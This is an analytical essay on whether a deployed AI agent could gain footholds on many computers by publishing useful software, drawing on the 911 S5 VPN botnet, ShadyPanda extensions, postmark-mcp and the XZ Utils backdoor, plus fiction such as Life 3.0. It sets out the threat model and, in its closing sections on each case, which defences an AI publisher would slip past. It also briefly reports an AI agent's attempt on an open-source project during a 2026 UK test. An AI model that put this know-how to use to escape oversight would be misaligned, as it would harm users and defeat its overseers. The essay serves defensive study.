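# How a deployed AI could spread through software people willingly install

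## The question, and how software reaches a computer

The software supply chain is the path programs take from the people who write them to the people who run them. Research on its security has mostly concerned human attackers, who hide harmful code in programs or updates that their victims already trust. Software can now also come from AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, edit files and use the internet. An agent can write a program, publish it and release new versions with little human help. Could it get its code onto many machines by offering something useful, and would anyone notice?

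The Live Science article *You can't patch your way out of it* describes a laboratory worm that uses a language model to find and exploit flaws in one device after another without human guidance. The worm was built at the University of Toronto and the security firm CleverHans. It has to break into each device, whereas owners willingly install a program they want, grant it the permissions it needs and may recommend it to friends.

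No public case shows an AI agent doing this from start to finish. There are cases of the separate pieces, though, and the evidence is much better for some pieces than for others. For the answer to be yes, four things have to hold:

1. People adopt the software because it is useful to them.
2. The software carries a function that its users do not know about, either from the first release or through a later update.
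3. The function stays unnoticed long enough to matter.
4. The AI benefits from the access.

Getting software adopted is becoming easier in one respect. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) lists, as one benefit of coding agents, that they can install the outside code they need without asking the user. So another AI sometimes chooses the software, and a person may never see the download page.

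How long malicious code goes unnoticed is usually measured by time to detection, the time between its release and its public discovery. Even a malicious release that lasts only a few hours can do damage if enough machines download it in that time.

Evidence on how the AI would benefit is the hardest to find. A foothold is code running on someone else's computer that its author can still use or direct. Human attackers have used footholds to make money and steal secrets. It is less clear what an AI agent would gain from one, partly because code that an AI wrote is not a running copy of that AI. The older cases all have human authors, so they are mainly evidence about adoption, hidden functions and detection. For each case, one can ask what would change in an AI-authored variant, where an AI agent wrote and published the software. Sometimes nothing may change, because the defence never depended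 on who the author was.

### From source code to a running program

Suppose a programmer writes a free program that sorts photographs by date and place. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework of security requirements for software. Its introduction, *Supply chain threats*, marks nine points between a producer like her and her users where something can go wrong.

She starts by writing source code, the text of the program, which other programmers can read. She keeps it in a public repository, an online store that records every change. As the project's maintainer, she can accept changes and publish releases. After a few months, a stranger sends her a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which fixes a fault with sideways pictures. She reads it and accepts it.

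Her users trust her both to mean well and to read carefully. SLSA treats failures of the two as separate threats. One is a producer who deliberately writes code that harms the user. Another is a change to the source that does not reflect what the producer intended, including a change by someone authorized to make changes. Version 1.0 of the framework did not address threats to the source, but later editions of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* explain requirements for source code as well as for the steps after it.

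The programmer's software includes other people's code for reading dates out of image files and for drawing maps. Each piece of that code is a dependency, meaning software that another program includes and relies on. Her dependencies have their own dependencies. SLSA's documentation calls them "highly recursive", and each has its own producer, source code and release process, with the same weak points as hers. SLSA represents them as a directed acyclic graph, a network whose arrows run from ingredient to product and never loop back. A small component far down the network can therefore end up inside a great many programs above it. Someone who installs the photo sorter also relies on the honesty and care of maintainers whose names neither the user nor the programmer knows.

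The build then turns source code, which people can read, into the program that users run. For a small project, this may happen on the maintainer's laptop. Larger projects tend to use a server that fetches the source and dependencies, follows build instructions and produces a file. Hardly anyone reads that file, since most of it is instructions for a processor. Users trust whoever controls the build machine to make the file match the source. SLSA defines a build threat as one in which an adversary adds behaviour to the finished product without changing its source. Reading every line in the repository would not reveal the addition. One remedy is provenance, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file. Google Cloud's *Software supply chain threats* recommends it as a way to confirm that software came from a trusted build system and not from outside the official process.

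The programmer may also sign the finished file. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark showing that someone used a particular key to approve the file and that the file has not changed since. Users trust the key's owner to guard it. If an outside authority has tied the key to a name, they also trust that authority to have checked the name, but neither the owner nor the authority has vouched for what the program does.

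She publishes the result on a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, which is a public store from which developers' tools download packages automatically. A program for a less technical public would go to an app store or her own website, and users would trust it in much the same way. The registry's operators have to make sure that whoever uploads under her account is entitled to, and that users receive the file she uploaded. People often assume that the operators do more. As the security company Checkmarx points out, anyone can sign up and publish a package on a public registry, including attackers. SLSA describes a stricter arrangement, in which the registry checks the provenance of each new upload and the user's package manager, the tool that fetches and installs packages, checks it again before installation.

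Finally, a user types the name of the photo sorter and runs it. The user has to rely partly on their own judgement that this is the right package and not a lookalike with a similar name. Once running, the program can usually access whatever the user can, unless the operating system confines it.

After a program is installed, the programmer keeps releasing updates, which are new versions that replace the one on the computer, often automatically. Automatic updates help because security fixes do little for people who never install them. But the user decided to trust the program once, based on the version that existed that day, and that decision carries over to every later version and to whoever holds the publishing rights by then. Vyskočil and colleagues find it "particularly devious" when a dependency with a trustworthy past turns malicious in a minor upgrade. They list the March 2026 attack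 on Axios, a component that programs use to make web requests, among the noteworthy recent supply chain attacks.

Most of the technical checks along this path test whether a file is faithful to an earlier stage, and very few test what the file is for. SLSA's definition of source integrity includes ensuring that the source code reflects the producer's intent. If the producer intends harm, a chain that works perfectly will deliver harmful software with a valid signature and provenance. According to its documentation, SLSA does not solve the problem of malicious producers of closed-source software, whose code outsiders cannot read. It helps indirectly with open-source software, because the checks make it harder to hide malicious behaviour by leaving it out of the public source, where somebody may find it.

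That limit matters a good deal for the AI-authored variant. An AI agent that publishes its own program is the producer, so its file passes a check that confirms the file came from the producer. Detection then depends on someone reading the code, watching what it does on a machine, or having some reason to doubt the publisher.

### Four documented routes

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software or updates they already trust. Documented cases of these attacks, and of products that were dishonest from the start, follow four routes. SLSA gives an example of each.

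- The operator of a product is dishonest, as with SpySheriff, a malicious program that its producer offered as protection against spyware.
- A contributor gains control of an honest project, or of one of its dependencies, and publishes a harmful version, as with the JavaScript package event-stream.
- Intruders break into a supplier's build, as at SolarWinds, so that the supplier's own releases carry their code.
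- Someone steals the credentials of a publishing account and uploads a harmful file under a good name, as at Codecov.

On the last two routes, an honest supplier can notice signs of tampering, such as a release nobody remembers making or a file that does not match the source. When a contributor takes over a project, other maintainers may still check their work. A dishonest operator has no honest colleague watching and does not need a break-in or a stolen password.

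Malicious applications that people install for their advertised purpose are not rare. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro described a campaign called EvilAI, in which attackers offered their own applications rather than compromising trusted vendors. The applications had plain names that matched their advertised purpose, such as Recipe Lister and Manual Finder, and often circulated for months before anyone identified them as threats. Trend Micro sells protection against such programs, so it has an interest in making them seem common, but months is a long time to go undetected. People ran the campaign, not an AI, but it suggests that modest usefulness and a believable name can be enough to get a program adopted.

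### Where the idea comes from

A program spread in much this way in 1975, though it involved no AI in today's sense. John Walker, a programmer at a large American engineering company, had written a guessing game called ANIMAL, and other users of Univac mainframe computers were asking him for copies. Walker recounts in *The Animal Episode* that mailing magnetic tapes was a chore, so he added a routine that copied the game into the directories its player could reach while the player answered questions. About a week after he released it in San Francisco, the game had reached a company machine near Washington, D.C., and within a month or so it had spread to many other sites through the tapes they exchanged. It exploited no flaw in the operating system. It stopped spreading in 1976, when a new version of the operating system changed the format of the tables the routine relied on.

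ANIMAL meets two of the four conditions. People wanted the game, and it carried a function they had not asked for. They also noticed it, some because the game started when they were trying to run an engineering program, but the managers of the machines were amused. Walker had hoped to make them think about what a less friendly author could have done, and by his account nearly all of them missed the point. ANIMAL spread widely but gave him no continuing access, because he could not direct the copies once the tapes were in the mail.

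In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel, an intelligent program named P-1 takes over most of the computers in the United States, but it does so by breaking in. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came closer to the idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay on the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He was answering Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he wrote, "you could come up with 'helpful advice' that would incidentally set you free." *satchlj's shortform*, a forum post, quotes the passage at length. The masters want advice rather than software, but in both cases the machine gets out through something people choose to accept. In 2015 the fifth Terminator film brought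 the plot to a popular audience, with the hostile AI Skynet about to reach the public as an eagerly awaited operating system.

The earliest verifiable text that clearly states the risk and gives reasons for it, rather than only using it as a plot, is the opening story of *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. The magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a secretive group called the Omegas has built an AI, Prometheus, and needs money quickly. Computer games seem like the best product. The Omegas estimate that Prometheus could make a hit in 24 hours with $1 million of rented computing, and that the game might bring in $250 million in a week. A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it. If customers ran a complicated program by Prometheus on internet-connected computers, the Omegas would have "no way of knowing that it wouldn't,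 say, start virally spreading itself online."

The specialist's case rests on the difficulty of confining a game. The Omegas were already selling small services that ran on code by Prometheus, but only inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no network connection. For audio transcription, one sound file went in, one text file came out, and the system then erased everything and started afresh. A game with heavy graphics cannot run this way because it needs full use of the player's hardware. The team also worries that a skilled customer would take the game apart, find the virtual machine and investigate what was inside. So the team sells animated films instead, giving up games and, for the time being, the rest of the software market, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

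This fictional story offers reasons for a worry but no evidence that the worry is sound. Prometheus never tries to escape through a product, and the story does not explain how it would. The story also assumes that nobody could check a complicated program well enough to rule out a hidden function. That is an empirical question, and real cases provide some evidence about it.

Real developers have since been far less cautious than the Omegas. Vyskočil and colleagues note that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as the laptop's owner. They propose a remedy similar to the one in the story, which is to treat both the agent and its code as untrusted and keep the agent in a container, a walled-off environment on the developer's machine. This protects the developer while the agent works, but someone who later installs the finished program runs it outside the container.

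## Free VPNs and browser extensions that worked as promised

Some people have already done nearly what the AI would have to do. They gave away a program that people wanted, kept control of it, and used it for something its users did not know about. Three of these cases are well documented publicly: a family of free VPN programs behind a criminal service that ran for about eight years, a set of browser extensions that became malicious after working as promised for years, and an email tool for AI agents that became malicious after two days.

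### Free VPNs that rented out their users' connections

A VPN (virtual private network) program sends a computer's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. Websites then see the server's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, instead of the user's. Many people install one for privacy. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *United States v. Wang* (2023) that YunHe Wang and others began developing and distributing free Windows VPN programs, with names like ProxyGate, MaskVPN and DewVPN, in about 2011. According to prosecutors, the programs worked but also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for Wang's servers to send commands to the computer.

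Wang has not stood trial, so the account below is the prosecutors'. In August 2026 he was still in custody in Singapore, fighting extradition to the United States (Lum, 2026, *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings*).

In about 2014, Wang launched a service called 911 S5, which made money from the backdoor. Customers paid to send their internet traffic through a stranger's home computer, so that a bank or shop would see the stranger's IP address. They could choose the computer by country, city or zip code. According to the indictment, MaskVPN infected a ThinkPad belonging to a resident of Frisco, Texas, on March 16, 2021, and in April a customer who had paid in Bitcoin connected through it five times without the owner's knowledge.

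The network included 19 million IP addresses, 613,841 of them in the United States. News reports usually give the 19 million figure as the network's size, but one computer can appear under several addresses over the years because internet providers reassign many home addresses. Prosecutors say only that the network included "millions" of computers. Wang received about $99 million from sales between 2018 and July 2022. The government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came through the network, with losses above $5.9 billion.

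Some of these people had not chosen a VPN. According to the FBI, some copies came inside pirated games and other software and installed silently. Wang also allegedly paid distributors to bundle his code with other downloads. Nobody has published a breakdown, so we can't use the 19 million figure to estimate how many people a useful free program attracts by itself. The most specific figure in the indictment is 346 known computers in the Eastern District of Texas, infected through downloads of three of the VPN programs between April 2020 and July 2022.

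Investigators discovered the scheme through card fraud, not through the people who had installed the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, customers of 911 S5 in Ghana and the United States had used its addresses to place about 2,525 orders with stolen cards at an online shop for the American military. Fraud checks stopped most of the orders, and investigators traced the addresses to the proxy service.

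A security breach forced 911 S5 offline in July 2022, according to *Massive "911 S5" Botnet Affecting Nearly 19 Million IP Addresses Worldwide*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT. The backdoors stayed in place, and in May 2023 the indictment warned that someone could rebuild the network at any time. By October it was back under the name CloudRouter. Singapore police arrested Wang on May 24, 2024. The authorities seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, closed the backdoors.

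The first shutdown came eight years after launch, and the arrest came after ten. Detection took less time than that, at least in part, because some security software seems to have flagged the programs earlier. Prosecutors allege that Wang used coercion to get companies to put his programs on their approved lists, which suggests that someone was blocking them. VPNCentral's *FBI Advises Deleting PaladinVPN, DewVPN, MaskVPN, and More* reports that the vendor of PaladinVPN, one of six programs the FBI has linked to the service, told customers to ignore a correct warning from Microsoft Defender that it was a trojan. The vendor also pointed worried customers to VPNCentral's own review as reassurance.

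### Extensions that changed after years in the store

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser. Google and Microsoft run stores for them, and the browser normally installs new versions without asking. In December 2025, Koi Security, which sells monitoring of such software, described a campaign by a group it calls ShadyPanda. Its headline figure of 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users combines two rather different things.

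About 300,000 of the installs belong to five extensions that Koi found had behaved legitimately for years. The publisher had uploaded three of them in 2018 and 2019, including Clean Master, which gained more than 200,000 installs and carried the "Featured" and "Verified" badges. In mid-2024, an update made all five check a server every hour for new code to run and send the operators the address of every page the user visited. Koi published its findings roughly a year and a half later.

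The other 4 million installs belong to five more Edge extensions that the same publisher released around 2023. Koi describes two of them as comprehensive spyware, including WeTab, a new-tab page with 3 million installs. Koi does not report that these extensions were ever harmless, so they are closer to the EvilAI applications than to Clean Master. They were still in Microsoft's store when the report came out, but Microsoft later said it had removed the Edge extensions Koi identified, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*.

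According to Koi, the group learned from its early campaigns to wait before misusing an extension. In 2023, it put out 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions that earned it hidden commissions when people shopped online. In early 2024, it moved on to extensions that redirected web searches, and these kept disappearing from the stores within weeks or months. The dates don't fit this account well, because Clean Master and two other extensions were in the stores by 2019, four years before the wallpaper extensions. The group may have planned the change from the beginning, or it may have had an honest product and found a more profitable use for it. Koi connects the campaigns through shared servers and similarities in their code, which is evidence of who controlled the extensions but not much evidence of when they decided to misuse them.

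It makes no difference to a store or a user which is true, because according to Koi, someone who inspected Clean Master thoroughly in 2022 would have found a legitimate program.

At the end of December, Koi Security raised its estimate for ShadyPanda to 5.6 million users, after tracing more than 100 further extensions through shared web addresses. It counted nine as actively malicious and more than 85 as "dormant sleepers", meaning harmless so far. That label is a prediction based on the group's record, and some may never become malicious. Koi also attributed 18 extensions to the same operators. These had 2.2 million users and collected the links, passwords and participant lists of online meetings. Koi stressed that these extensions, which included video downloaders and meeting timers, worked as advertised and had good reviews from users.

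### An email tool that turned in two days

The last case is smaller, but the software was meant for AI agents to use. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way for AI assistants to operate other software, and an MCP server gives them a particular set of actions. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had written an MCP server so that assistants could send messages through its service. On September 15, 2025, someone else published a copy on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

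The first 15 versions of the package did what they were supposed to do. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) reported a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi Security found the change because its automated system flagged a difference in behaviour between versions, and the company reported the package on September 25, eight days after the release. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, he gave none and deleted the package.

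Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates every version of postmark-mcp, from the first to the last, to between September 15 and 17. The fifteen clean releases therefore spanned only about two days, which makes it hard to believe Koi's claim that the tool betrayed the long-standing trust of developers who had come to depend on it. Koi also estimates that the tool leaked between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, but admits that this is guesswork, based on the assumption that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use.

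The case is also not a pure example of an operator's own product, because both the useful code and the trusted name belonged to someone else. Postmark had never published the tool on npm and had no involvement with the package. The account behind the package still looked respectable, because it appeared to belong to a working software engineer in Paris and had published 31 other packages.

| Case | Reach | Hidden function active | Time to exposure | What exposed it |
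|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 VPN programs | Millions of computers, over 19 million addresses | About 2014 to July 2022, and again by October 2023 | About eight years to first shutdown; no clear date of detection | An investigation of card fraud |
| Clean Master and four other extensions | About 300,000 installs | From mid-2024 | About a year and a half | Research by a security company |
| postmark-mcp | 1,643 downloads | From September 17, 2025 | Eight days | An automated comparison of versions |

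### What the defences check, and when

Of the three cases, only the extensions had to pass an app store's review before being offered to the public. None of the routes that prosecutors describe for the VPN programs went through an app store, and anyone with an account can publish on npm.

Koi Security blames the extension stores for checking extensions at submission but not monitoring them afterwards. It sells that kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Koi's own account also says that stores removed ShadyPanda's earlier extensions after people reported them, so the stores evidently did sometimes act after approval. But even diligent reviewers can judge only the file in front of them. In 2019 there was apparently nothing wrong with that file, and after mid-2024 the instructions that mattered came from a server outside the store. At that point a reviewer could have seen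 that the extension was able to fetch and run new code, and a store could treat that ability as a reason to refuse an update. Review also did some harm, because the badges it led to made Clean Master look safer than a stranger's program should.

Permissions determine what a program can access, and users usually grant them once, at installation. The extensions that spied on meetings all requested access to at least 28 video-meeting services, whatever their stated purpose. Koi Security points out that a tool for downloading Twitter videos has no reason to access Zoom. A careful user could have noticed this mismatch on the first day, and an automated check at the store could have flagged it.

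The other two products had no such mismatch. A VPN handles all of a computer's traffic by design, and an email tool has to be able to send email, so the hidden function needed little access beyond what the advertised function already had. Permissions therefore tend to limit a dishonest program to harms close to its stated purpose. That limit is still useful, because a program that sorts photographs and has no network access cannot rent out its user's connection.

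A sandbox enforces limits of this kind while the program runs. Browsers keep extensions away from most of the rest of the computer, and Koi Security reports no case in which ShadyPanda's code got out of the browser. This gave the victims limited protection, since many people do their banking, email and work in a browser. MaskVPN was an ordinary Windows program with no comparable restrictions, and Koi describes postmark-mcp as having no sandbox at all. A sandbox would have kept postmark-mcp away from other files on the machine, but not from the emails its users gave it to send. The Omegas ran their transcription service with no network connection, but a VPN or an email tool needs one to work.

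Monitoring outgoing traffic means checking where a computer sends data for as long as the program runs. Of the five defences, it depends least on what the program was like when the user installed it. But somebody has to do the monitoring, and most of the computers in 911 S5 were in people's homes. A VPN also normally sends large amounts of data to unfamiliar servers.

Companies are better placed to detect this. After Koi published the technical traces of one campaign, a corporate security team found one of those traces in its own systems and contacted Koi. That led Koi to a supposed Google Translate extension in Opera's store with almost a million installs. Monitoring seems to work much better once someone has published what to look for. A traffic alert also exposed an AI agent's attempt on an open-source project during a UK government test in 2026. For postmark-mcp, Snyk recommended blocking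 the developer's domain in outgoing traffic and searching email logs for the hidden copies. The logs were probably the better place to look, because the tool passed each message to Postmark's servers, which delivered it.

The final defence is remote removal, in which a store or an authority disables copies that people have already installed. It can start only once someone has identified the program, and it is easy to confuse with removing the program from a store. Deleting postmark-mcp from npm stopped new downloads, but installed copies went on forwarding email until their owners uninstalled them. OSV's public database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) recorded the package as malicious the day after Koi's report, but it could help only people who checked. Koi similarly complains that after the stores removed Clean Master and the other four, the code remained in browsers that already had it.

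911 S5 shows how much work removal can take when no store can reach the infected machines. When the service shut down in 2022, every backdoor stayed in place. Closing them in 2024 took a court-authorised operation involving the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany. Even then, the FBI published instructions for finding and deleting the VPN programs by hand.

### If an AI had been the publisher

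Checks on a program's origin, including code signatures, would not have flagged MaskVPN or Clean Master, and they would not flag a program that an AI published itself. postmark-mcp is the exception because it was an impersonation, but an AI with a useful product of its own would not need to impersonate another one. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that anyone who got the genuine version from Postmark's own GitHub page would have been safe.

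The remaining defences do not depend on who wrote the software. Narrow permissions and a sandbox restrict a program in the same way whether its author is a person or an AI. Koi's system flagged version 1.0.16 because the tool had started to behave differently, and it would have done so whoever had added the extra line. These defences should have the same strengths and gaps against software written by an AI.

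This kind of patience could become much easier, however. Koi Security argues that keeping dozens of harmless extensions going for years takes money, organisation and discipline that most criminals lack. That might not be much of an obstacle for an AI agent that can write and maintain small programs cheaply. If so, a long harmless history would become weaker evidence of good intentions, and a long list of versions, which took two days to produce in the case of postmark-mcp, would be almost no evidence at all. This is a projection from the human cases, since there is no documented case of an AI running such a campaign. Inspection is getting easier too. Koi already uses AI agents to help analyse every new version of every extension, a job far too large for human reviewers.

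Wang faces up to 65 years in prison, and the authorities have seized assets worth about $30 million. It is unclear what could similarly deter an AI agent. But 911 S5 also needed about 150 rented servers, domain names and a way to collect payment, and investigators can seize or block these without establishing who wrote the software. An AI directing many footholds would probably need some of the same infrastructure, though one copying only certain emails would need far less.

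Most free software is very likely honest, although these investigations cannot show what share is dishonest because they started from suspicious programs. Stores do remove bad products, as ShadyPanda's short-lived early extensions and Microsoft's action after Koi's report show. These are good reasons not to treat every free VPN or extension as a trap, and they count against the idea that an AI could release a few handy tools and rely on keeping its access for good.

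A free program that is honest now may not stay honest. Koi's evidence suggests that a survey of honest free software in early 2024 would have included Clean Master, and the 85 or more extensions that Koi calls sleepers would pass as honest today. Removal also has to wait until somebody finds the problem. In these cases a security company or a fraud investigator found it, and for Clean Master that took about a year and a half after the update.

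## XZ Utils: a helpful contributor who gained control

The people behind MaskVPN and Clean Master had to attract their own users, but someone who takes over an established project inherits its users and the trust that earlier maintainers earned. The best-documented takeover of this kind happened to XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools. Lasse Collin had maintained them as an unpaid hobby since 2009. In early 2024, a co-maintainer using the name Jia Tan published two releases that contained a backdoor.

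Few people chose to install XZ Utils. It came with Linux, the family of free operating systems that many servers run. Groups such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu combine Linux with thousands of other programs into a complete system, called a distribution. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu used XZ Utils. Several distributions had also linked it, through another component, to OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not need XZ Utils, but this link let the backdoor work. Anyone with the backdoor's key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in.

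### More than two years of useful work

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox pieced the story together from emails and code changes. Jia Tan's first contribution, on October 29, 2021, was a small settings file for text editors. Jia Tan then sent more patches (changes submitted to a maintainer for approval), and Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in hindsight. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept them. In May, Dennis Ens, another newcomer, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ.

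Collin apologised and said Jia Tan had been helping him off the list and might get a bigger role. The complaints became harsher. In June, Collin explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand off part of the work. On June 29, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

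Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in data breaches. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that some of the accounts had encryption keys created on the day of their first post or a few days before. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who goes by one name, told the outlet that this looked like a network of fake accounts but could still be coincidence. The pressure probably hurried Collin, but he had talked about a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst of the pressure, citing the help he was getting.

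Jia Tan did real work for the project. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which examined the project's code changes, emails and online discussions, reports that only eight changes contained malicious code. Over those years, Jia Tan mainly contributed documentation and translation rather than program code, but also answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's changes reasonably well. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), the account wrote more than 500 patches across several projects.

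Collin later checked the work change by change and published his notes on the Tukaani website, where he hosts the project. He judged nearly all of it fine, and he dates the first step towards the backdoor to January 2024. Jia Tan needed only steady, mostly good work to gain control, and comes across in the notes as an ordinary colleague. Some of the changes had bugs that Collin had to fix, and he sometimes gave in because Jia Tan kept insisting.

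Almost 28 months passed between Jia Tan's first patch and the first malicious release. By the end of December 2022, only fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan had enough control to add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 built a release for the first time. Jia Tan then did mostly honest work for most of another year. It is not clear why, but whoever ran the account may have needed the time to prepare, or may have wanted a longer track record before risking it.

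### Thirty-four days in circulation

The first malicious release, version 5.6.0, came out on February 24, 2024, and a revised version followed on March 9. Detection took 34 days, counting from the first release to the public warning on March 29.

During those weeks, Jia Tan pressed distributions to adopt the new version, emailing a Fedora developer about it. An account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to take the revised release, and on March 28, the day before the public warning, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

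Distributions usually put a new version into a testing edition first, where users expect faults, and only later into a stable one. The malicious releases had mostly reached only testing editions. They were in Debian's unstable and testing editions, in Fedora's development edition, Rawhide, and in the Fedora 40 beta. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, also names openSUSE. Linux Compatible, a Linux news site, lists security updates from Arch, Gentoo and Kali, but Cox points out that Arch and Gentoo had not connected OpenSSH, the login program, to XZ Utils, so the backdoor could not reach it there. Momjian wrote in *Security lessons from liblzma*, on the day of the warning, that the code had not reached most stable systems, such as those of Debian and Ubuntu. As far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody used the backdoor.

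Reviewers missed the backdoor partly because a project like XZ publishes its source code both in a public repository and as a single-file archive for each release, which many distributions download and build from. The part of the malicious material that activated the backdoor was only in the archives, so someone could have read the repository's whole history without seeing it. The rest was in the repository but did nothing without that part. Release archives normally contain some files that the repository does not, so a difference between the two was no cause for alarm.

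In *xz backdoor* (2024), a page on the Tukaani website, Collin states that Jia Tan created and signed both archives. The signatures were genuine because Jia Tan was authorized to publish releases. Comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the mismatch, but rebuilding the program from the archive alone would have reproduced the backdoor. Arch switched to building XZ from the public repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor.

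An early warning came on March 4, when a tool that checks programs for memory errors began reporting a fault in XZ on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan published a supposed fix within days. Cox calls it an effective misdirection, and Jia Tan's two years of good work probably made it easier to believe.

The attack was also close to failing for an unrelated reason. On February 29, a developer proposed removing XZ from the component that connected it to OpenSSH, as part of a general effort to cut dependencies. There is no sign that the developer suspected anything. The component's maintainers accepted the change on March 5, and Cox thinks it would have defeated the attack, presumably once distributions had picked it up.

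### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, was running Debian's unstable edition. In a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), on the Linux news site LWN, he explained that he was measuring small differences in speed and wanted little else running on the machine. The OpenSSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong, and he traced that time to code from XZ Utils. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after some updates, the same kind of memory checker had given an odd warning during his automated tests of PostgreSQL.

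In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the malicious release and 0.3 seconds without it. He had first assumed that someone had compromised Debian's copy, and he told readers he was not a security researcher. Debian returned to an older version on March 28, the day he reported the problem privately.

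Freund's discovery could be credited to open source working as it should, or to luck. Molly took the first view in The Intercept, arguing that the discovery was "only possible due to the open nature of the project". Much supports this view. Freund could inspect every component involved, compare the archive with the repository and publish what he found without asking a vendor's permission. Distributions' practice of releasing software in stages also helped, because the code reached people like him before it reached most stable systems.

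Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". He was not looking for a backdoor, and he noticed a side effect that a more efficient one might not have had. The hosts of the podcast Oxide and Friends credit his habit of digging into details. That seems fair, but a defence can't rely on someone with that habit happening to measure the right machine at the right time.

Openness explains how quickly Freund proved his suspicion but does much less to explain why he had it, since code review, signatures and an automated warning had all failed to stop the release. The 34 days are therefore a poor guide to how long a similar backdoor would usually last. A slightly faster backdoor might have reached stable editions and stayed there for years. One expert in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) says that people found similar methods elsewhere after XZ, and guesses that this was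 because analysts had started looking, not because attackers were copying the idea. The same expert mentions earlier cases in which overworked owners handed a project to an attacker who simply asked for it. The event-stream takeover is one such case.

### What has changed since

Collin published clean releases on May 29, 2024. According to Przymus and Durieux, a long-term contributor has become the second maintainer, and the project is more active than it was before Jia Tan arrived. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025.

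Volunteers elsewhere have not seen as much improvement. Tidelift, which sells support for open-source software, surveyed maintainers in 2024 and found that about three in five were unpaid, Cybersecurity Dive reported. About two-thirds said they trusted their contributors less. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. It is unclear whether this money will reach maintainers. Technology companies pledged more than $30 million in help after Log4Shell, a serious flaw found in a common component in 2021. Aeva Black, who led the open-source security programme at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Cybersecurity Dive that the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised".

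Maintainers also have a new source of work. The news site Axios reported in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that AI agents were flooding them with vague reports of security flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that AI-written reports became very good within a few months, according to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Good reports are more useful, but someone still has to fix the flaws. A tired maintainer today has at least as much reason to welcome a capable stranger as Collin had.

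Copies of the backdoor are still around. In August 2025, Binarly reported more than 35 compromised images on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-made software environments. Twelve were Debian images from March 2024, and other people had built the rest on top of them. The true number is probably higher, because Binarly scanned only Debian-based images and only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Binarly began the search after detecting the malicious code in a customer's systems.

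Debian declined to remove its old images because they are outdated, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly partly accepts this. The practical danger is small because an attacker would need the backdoor's key and a network connection to a copy running OpenSSH. But seventeen months after every major distribution knew about the backdoor, anyone who builds on one of these images without checking its date still gets it.

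### What the same work would cost an AI

The XZ attack mainly required competent work over a long time from whoever ran the Jia Tan account. Przymus and Durieux think that language models could reduce the work such an attack requires. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* quotes a stronger claim, that models have already reduced three years of reputation building to months or weeks, but neither source offers a measurement.

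The kind of work Jia Tan did somewhat supports the prediction. Much of it was documentation, translation and small fixes, and Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan was already using automatic translation. Language models now do all of this cheaply. Mozilla's experience suggests that they can also find faults that maintainers are glad to hear about, which is more valuable than most of what Jia Tan offered.

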